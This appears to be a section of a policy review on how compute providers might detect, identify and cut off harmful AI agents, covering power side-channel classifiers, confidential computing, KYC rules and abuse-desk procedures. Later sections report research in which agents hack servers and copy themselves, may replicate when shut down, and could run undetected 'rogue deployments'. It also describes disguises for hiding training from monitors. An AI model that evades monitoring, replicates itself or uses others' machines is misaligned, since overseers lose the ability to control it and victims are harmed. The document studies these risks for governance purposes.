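In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip to measure the current from outside. They made 930 five-second recordings, with 10 million readings a second, covering 17 downloadable language models and 25 non-AI workloads, one of which was an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

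They also tried four disguises that made training look more like inference. After learning from the other disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of them. The fourth disguise trained only a small add-on to the model, mixed with ordinary inference. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect a brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. All the recordings came from one chip, so the method may work less well on others. Somebody also has to install and guard the probes.

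*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) describes a different method for cases where neither the machine nor its owner can be trusted. It checks for delays in a chip's calculations and memory, which can show that the chip is busy with other work.

These results matter for rules about training, but they don't help a provider find agents. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier would put an agent's model in the same class as chatbots and translation services, because they all do inference. Rahman and Tajdari's wouldn't separate any of these from video rendering or cryptocurrency mining, because it only detects whether a job is training.

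Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE that can make finer distinctions. It told different families of inference apart with 87–93% accuracy, but the detailed measurements it relied on made the work take 13 to 54 times as long, which no commercial customer would accept.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* discusses another idea, which is to log which parts of a model run. Many large models contain specialised parts, or *experts*, and use only a few of them for each token. A log of the experts used could show whether a customer mostly wanted code, reasoning or facts. None of the companies Ansari examined offers such a log to its customers.

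A log of the model's choice of experts might also reveal far more than intended. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed users' text from these choices. A provider that kept the log to avoid reading its customers' conversations might end up with a near-copy of them.

Even a classifier that identified inference perfectly would have trouble separating good agents from bad ones. Two agents could use the same model in much the same way, one to fill in a customer's order and the other to test stolen payment cards. They would differ in their instructions and in what happens at the online shop.

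Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways of governing computing through hardware. Billing records and, when customers cooperate, workload classification are ready for use now. Chips that securely count their own operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. These chips would make compute accounting more reliable, but a secure count of operations wouldn't show what an agent did with them.

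### When one company hosts both parts

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also sell services that can run an agent's program and its model together, which makes the records much fuller. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes Amazon tools that log model calls and trace an agent's reasoning, and similar tools from Microsoft and Google.

Each service mainly records what happens on its own systems, so a task that moves from Amazon to Google leaves a partial record with each company. None of the three companies signs the record of each call, so an investigator can't use a signature to check whether someone has altered it. Amazon offers signed logs of requests to its services, but these don't protect the text that an agent's model read and wrote.

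A compute provider may also have no right to look at the records it stores, so it could hold a complete record of a fraud without ever reading it. For some models, Google puts the log of requests and answers in a database table that belongs to the customer, according to Ansari.

Companies that sell access to models also keep their own logs to detect abuse. Ansari reports that, by default, OpenAI keeps these for 30 days and Google for 90. OpenAI also lets approved customers keep their content out of the logs. A 30-day log can be deleted before an investigation starts, as it would have been in the Medicare breach, which Services Australia learned of after 83 days.

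Outsiders can see almost none of this. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers what someone could learn from public sources about an agent that an organisation runs for itself in the cloud. The agent leaves traces in the model provider's logs and the organisation's own, but both are private. Bills and chip activity are spread across many servers and hard to find unless they leak.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rates 15 of 20 possible controls on inference as "deployable", meaning that they already exist in some form as commercial products, not that they would satisfy a regulator. They include token counts for each request and logs that link requests to an account. The ratings are one researcher's reading of companies' documentation. A second person rated seven of the controls and gave five of them the same rating.

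Nearly all these controls need the cooperation of the company that runs the model. Ansari judged 17 of the 20 inadequate against a government that runs its own models, and the other three less than fully adequate.

### Keeping the contents from the host

Cloud customers have good reasons to keep their host from seeing their data. An operator's server may hold its own customers' addresses, passwords and private messages. Heim and colleagues report that providers open customers' data without permission only when they need to keep the machines running or the law compels them. In 2022, for example, the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.

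*Confidential computing* can prevent the host from reading the data even if it wants to. In outline, it works as follows.

1. The chip sets aside a protected area that the host can't read, although the host controls the rest of the machine.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the program in that area and signs it with a key built in at the factory.
3. The customer, or someone else who needs assurance, checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expected. Only then does the customer send in any private data.

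*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) sets out three requirements for cloud-hosted agents. The agent's data should stay private even if an attacker controls the cloud company's systems. Users should be able to check which model, tools and other agents take part in a task. Someone should supervise the agent's actions and be able to trace them to whoever is responsible.

The same technique could provide the proof that Chan and colleagues want from large customers. Suppose an auditor reads Larder's program, confirms that it attaches an ID to every request and keeps a log, and publishes the program's hash. Larder's compute provider can then check that the program in the protected area is the one the auditor read, without seeing Ana's shopping list.

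The check would show which program was running, but not what Ana had asked for or whether the model was about to order forty pairs of boots. Larder could also run a second program elsewhere that kept no log. The provider would therefore have to require proof for every large deployment, so it would again need a way to recognise large deployments.

Confidential computing for agents is also at an early stage. Ansari expects confidential inference to take another two or three years. Google Cloud already rents out confidential machines, but neither Google nor the three other companies in Ansari's study offered confidential inference through their usual model services. Earlier versions of the technology had serious flaws. Ansari's hardware paper lists several attacks on Intel's SGX, a system that creates protected areas in memory. Some of the attacks exploited tiny physical effects inside the chip.

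A protected area hides what a program is doing, but the host still knows who pays for it and which addresses it contacts. If Ana rents a server for a personal agent, the host may be able to see that it visits the websites of a pharmacy, a bank and a divorce lawyer, and learn a good deal about her without reading her instructions.

Chan and colleagues suggest giving each investigator only as much detail as the investigation needs. A compute provider could tell a regulator how many customers run large deployments without naming any of them. If the regulator wanted the name linked to one IP address, it would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator.

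## Can compute providers identify and cut off harmful agents?

A compute provider can give a regulator the name behind an IP address, but this helps only if the name is real. In a *know-your-customer (KYC) check*, a provider establishes who a customer is before serving them, as banks do to prevent money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require companies that rent out computing power for AI to make similar checks.

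### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim propose checking only the largest customers, those whose total compute use approaches the amount needed to train a model as advanced as GPT-4. A provider could keep a running total from its billing records and set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would have to cut off any customer who reached the threshold without passing the check.

A company would give the compute provider its registered name, address, tax number, directors and the purpose of its work. It would also have to name its *beneficial owners*, the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it, with their home addresses and identity numbers. The provider would compare these details with government registers, watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, and record whom it had served or refused. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer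 matched a high-risk profile, for example because it was on a sanctions list or its funding was unclear.

When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones. An AI company could likewise evade compute providers' checks by dividing its work among several providers or shell companies. Egan and Heim suggest that providers use *private set intersection* to look for customers who do this. It is a calculation that shows two providers which customers they share without revealing the rest. The providers would first need assurance that this didn't break competition law.

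The rules also need enforcing. US regulators didn't enforce the banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Egan and Heim's main scheme leaves out customers who only run finished models, so it would miss most agents. But in a footnote they consider an AI system that tries to rent computers for itself and spreads like a computer worm. They want providers to check that every customer is a legitimate legal entity, which an AI agent isn't. They also suggest a light identity check for everyone who rents cloud computers, and a full check only for the largest customers.

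The light check would help more in tracing agents, because it would cover even a customer with one cheap server, but it would be harder to carry out. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari points out that checks on training involve a few large customers with long jobs, while checks on running models involve huge numbers of small requests, many of them sent by programs.

### What the law requires in December 2026

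The US government proposed a check of roughly this kind in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Bombach, Brennan and colleagues explain in *Cloud Services Compliance* that the requirement would also have covered foreign resellers of US cloud services.

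The proposal has not become law, so it has not given US cloud companies a general duty to find out who their customers are. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024) traces it to a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a 2023 presidential order on AI. The president revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Public consultation on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* lists no later step.

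Export law now requires some checks, but their purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced US chips in other countries. Under a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or certain other countries. The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

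If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing that the use is prohibited. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) therefore expects data centres to ask about their customers' customers. Tracing an agent requires the same step, because the host's customer is often an operator with thousands of customers of its own.

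Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Parts of the rule may not survive. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed one.

Even if the rule survives, it will apply to few harmful agents. Its 750-chip limit is about 94 times the eight accelerators that could run thousands of agents in the earlier example. The rule also depends on where a company is based, so it doesn't cover a fraudster in Ohio with one rented server.

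Providers decide how to check most of their customers. A small customer may need only an email address and a payment card to sign up. Large customers usually negotiate with a sales team, and Egan and Heim think providers may already check that these customers will pay. Egan and Heim also expect providers to have ways to catch one customer posing as several to get around the terms of service.

Some in the industry would rather have providers act on abuse than check customers' identities. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), commenting on the 2024 proposal, argued that programmes to deter abuse, based on good security practice, would work better than know-your-customer (KYC) checks. A criminal can sign up with a stolen identity but still has to attack someone to profit, and the attack leaves traces. A provider that relies on those traces, however, can act only after the attack has begun.

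### From a complaint to a shutdown

Hosting companies usually have an *abuse desk*, a team that handles complaints about customers and enforces the terms of service. Suppose a shoe shop finds that someone has tried 3,000 stolen card numbers from one IP address in 20 minutes. The address belongs to an invented hosting company, Northgate. A shutdown might go like this:

1. The shop sends Northgate the address, the times and part of its log. Cloud companies reassign addresses, sometimes within hours, so a mistake over time zones could lead to an innocent customer. A competitor could also invent a complaint.
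2. Northgate looks up which account was using the address. The account may belong to a reseller, which then has to identify its own customer. It may also belong to a victim, like the Modal customer whose service OpenAI's agents used as a relay in July.
3. Northgate compares the complaint with its own records. It can see that the server contacted the shop at those times, but not what the encrypted requests contained. It can ask the customer to explain, but this would also warn a guilty one.
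4. Northgate disconnects the server from the internet but leaves its disk and memory intact. If it deleted the server instead, it might destroy the best evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed much of July's attack from logs on the rented computer. A copy of the agent on another company's server would carry on.
5. Northgate keeps the account details, payment records and a copy of the disk. The shop may never learn the customer's name, and the police may need a court order or subpoena to get it.

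Suppose the account belongs to Larder, and the person testing the cards is Dev, one of its 10,000 customers. If Northgate suspends Larder's server, it stops Dev but also interrupts everyone else's shopping. Larder could stop Dev with much less disruption by closing Dev's account. Northgate might forward the complaint to Larder and suspend the server only if Larder doesn't act within an hour. This is sensible for an established operator, but a dishonest operator could use the hour to move its agents elsewhere.

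Northgate should be surer before it suspends a server if a mistake would cost the customer more. In an invented example, the fraud costs its victims $500 an hour, and a suspension would cost an innocent customer $2,000 an hour. Suspension then does more good than harm only if Northgate is more than 80% sure it has the right customer.

A milder measure can be worthwhile with much weaker evidence. Limiting the server to a few requests a minute might prevent 90% of the fraud and cost an innocent customer $100 an hour. The limit would be worth imposing if Northgate were more than about 18% sure of the fraud, but full suspension would be better than the limit only if it were more than about 97% sure. The calculation changes if the agent is attacking a hospital, because an hour's delay could do far more harm.

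A wrongly suspended customer also needs a quick way to appeal. If Northgate reviews appeals after three days, the innocent customer in this example loses $144,000. A small business that keeps its website, email and agent with the same company might not be able to send the appeal from its usual email address.

If the agent relies on a commercial model, the model provider can also stop it by closing the account that pays for the model calls. This would disable every copy using that account, whichever companies host them. But someone first has to identify the account, which is the problem Chocron and colleagues describe. This method doesn't work on an agent that runs a downloaded model, because it has no such account.

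### Agents without an accountable customer

A compute provider can't help much if an agent has no customer behind it, or the wrong one.

| Where the agent runs | Why KYC doesn't identify its owner | Who might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's own computer | Nobody rents the computer | The owner's internet company, or police who find the computer |
| A hijacked account or server | The customer is a victim | The host or the victim, once they notice |
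| A host with weak checks, perhaps abroad | The name may be false, or the host may ignore complaints | The host's government, or companies that connect it to the internet |
| A decentralised network | Many separate owners supply the computers, often without knowing who is using them | The owner of each computer |

Running an agent at home no longer requires unusual equipment. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 13.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in four bits, so it fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. Running thousands of agents still requires many more chips, but a single agent is enough to defraud someone.

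Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, however strict, can't identify who is running an agent that has hijacked someone else's account. OpenAI's agents broke into four accounts in July, and better identity checks on those accounts might have led investigators to the victims more quickly, but not to OpenAI.

Foreign hosts limit what any one country's rules can do. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across other providers or countries. Egan and Heim fear that strict US rules could drive privacy-minded customers to countries with weaker ones, so they want an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering. The money-laundering body publishes a list of countries with poor safeguards and calls for extra checks on customers from those countries. A similar list for hosting could lead websites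 to treat traffic from careless hosts more cautiously, though this would also affect those hosts' honest customers.

In a *decentralised network*, software matches people who need computing power with owners of spare machines, and customers can often pay in cryptocurrency. There may be no central company that receives complaints or keeps a customer list. But many blockchains are public, so investigators can still follow payments from address to address, as Xiong and colleagues did with the money behind ERC-8004's reviewers. If the payments lead to an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the police could ask it for a name. Payments from an agent that earned its own cryptocurrency might not lead to such an exchange.

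### Can agents get computers without human help?

*Self-replication* would make a shutdown much harder. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself, including its model, on other machines without human supervision. An agent could do this because its owner told it to, or because it had escaped its owner's control.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested parts of AI models' ability to copy themselves using RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover getting money and computers, copying a model out of a company's systems, installing it elsewhere and keeping it running. The institute concluded that the five leading models it tested were not yet a credible threat. They could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled to pass know-your-customer (KYC) checks and to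 set up copies that would last.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models. Given ten attempts, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 when AISI used the hardest versions. AISI used simulated cloud companies and payment services where it could. It warned that a model could pass every separate task and still fail to carry out the whole sequence. In results from the third quarter of 2025, several of the abilities had improved, though AISI had seen this only in controlled, simplified settings.

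By May 2026, models had carried out the whole sequence in an experiment. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the research group Palisade Research tested three Qwen models, which anyone can download. Each model broke into a vulnerable server, copied itself there in full and started the copy, which then attacked another target. In one chain, the copying continued across three servers. In earlier research, models had copied themselves only to machines they already had access to.

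Know-your-customer (KYC) checks were one of the obstacles for models in RepliBench, but an agent that breaks into a server doesn't have to pass them. It still needs a machine that can run the model. The largest of the three models has 122 billion parameters and would take up about 61 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, far more than an ordinary web server can run at a useful speed. Machines with enough accelerators are expensive, so their owners have good reason to notice when someone else is using them.

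Whether copies would spread therefore depends partly on how quickly hosts remove them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy makes another every two days and hosts take a week to find and remove it. Each copy would leave an average of 3.5 successors, and a single agent would have about 150 descendants in the fourth generation. If hosts removed each copy within a day, it would leave half a successor on average and the agent would die out. This is why slow handling of abuse reports could matter more than weak identity checks, though Palisade's experiment didn't measure how long copies would survive when defenders try to remove them.

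A shutdown might prompt an agent to make copies of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. An agent could respond by copying itself because that is an effective way to complete its task. A provider that turns off one server should therefore check whether the agent has already started others, although the provider can check only within its own network.

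An agent might not need to leave its developer's computers. METR studied the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. To an outside compute provider, this would look like more work by a legitimate customer. The provider would know who the customer was, but only the AI company could notice that nobody had authorised the work.

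### Are there few enough hosts to watch?

The case for relying on compute providers is strongest if a few companies host most AI. The newsletter Interconnected made this case in 2023 by contrasting the more than 4,000 US banks with the handful of important cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Those companies already help banks meet strict rules, so the newsletter predicted that they would manage new ones.

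*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) argues that governments can count chips and keep them from particular buyers much more easily than they can data or software, because chips are physical. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them.

These arguments are mainly about building the most advanced models. Once a developer publishes a model, anyone with a suitable computer can run it. Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites a researcher, Alexander, who argues that highly capable downloadable models make control through a few large cloud providers partly obsolete.

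Smaller models can also make up some of the difference by doing more computation for each answer. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a four-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched larger reasoning models, such as a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, this way. They warn that malicious users could turn to downloadable models instead of trying to bypass the safeguards on commercial ones, but they still see oversight of cloud companies as useful alongside other measures. Someone who relies on the extra computation for thousands of agents may still have to rent accelerators.

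Checks on a few large hosts could limit how many powerful agents one person can run, and make it easier to find whoever is running them. They can't stop someone from running a few agents on a gaming computer. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield think that controls on computing power are poorly suited to dangerous models that need little of it, and they would exempt small users.

That exemption protects privacy. According to Heim and his co-authors, checks on companies that directly buy large amounts of AI computing would place almost no burden on consumers. Interconnected argues that the amount of computing is the wrong test, since a government would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny job. But to find that job, a provider would have to check every customer.

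Under the 2024 proposal, a cloud company would have had to check every customer to find the foreign ones, asking even Americans for proof of their status. *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital rights group CDT, lists what the company would have kept about each foreign customer, including their address, phone number, card or cryptocurrency wallet number, and the IP address and time of every visit to the account. CDT argued that this violated the principle of collecting as little data as possible. It also objected to a duty to report some customers to the government, because a US privacy law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids providers from handing over such details without a subpoena or other legal process.

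If 100 of a provider's million customers run harmful agents, checking every customer's identity means collecting the details of about 10,000 people for each customer who runs one. Those 100 are also the customers most likely to use someone else's identity. A thief who stole the records could use the identities in them to pass other providers' checks.

The cost would also fall unevenly on providers. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, complained that the proposal didn't clearly define which services it covered or what an adequate check would require. A large cloud company can pay lawyers to work that out, but a small host may not be able to. Interconnected supported KYC for cloud companies but expected it to strengthen the biggest ones, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea.

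A provider could avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping only the payment and connection records it needs anyway, deleting them after a fixed period, and asking for proof of identity only when a customer's use grows very large or a credible complaint arrives. The police would sometimes trace a server to a false name, but the provider could still disconnect it without knowing who the customer is.
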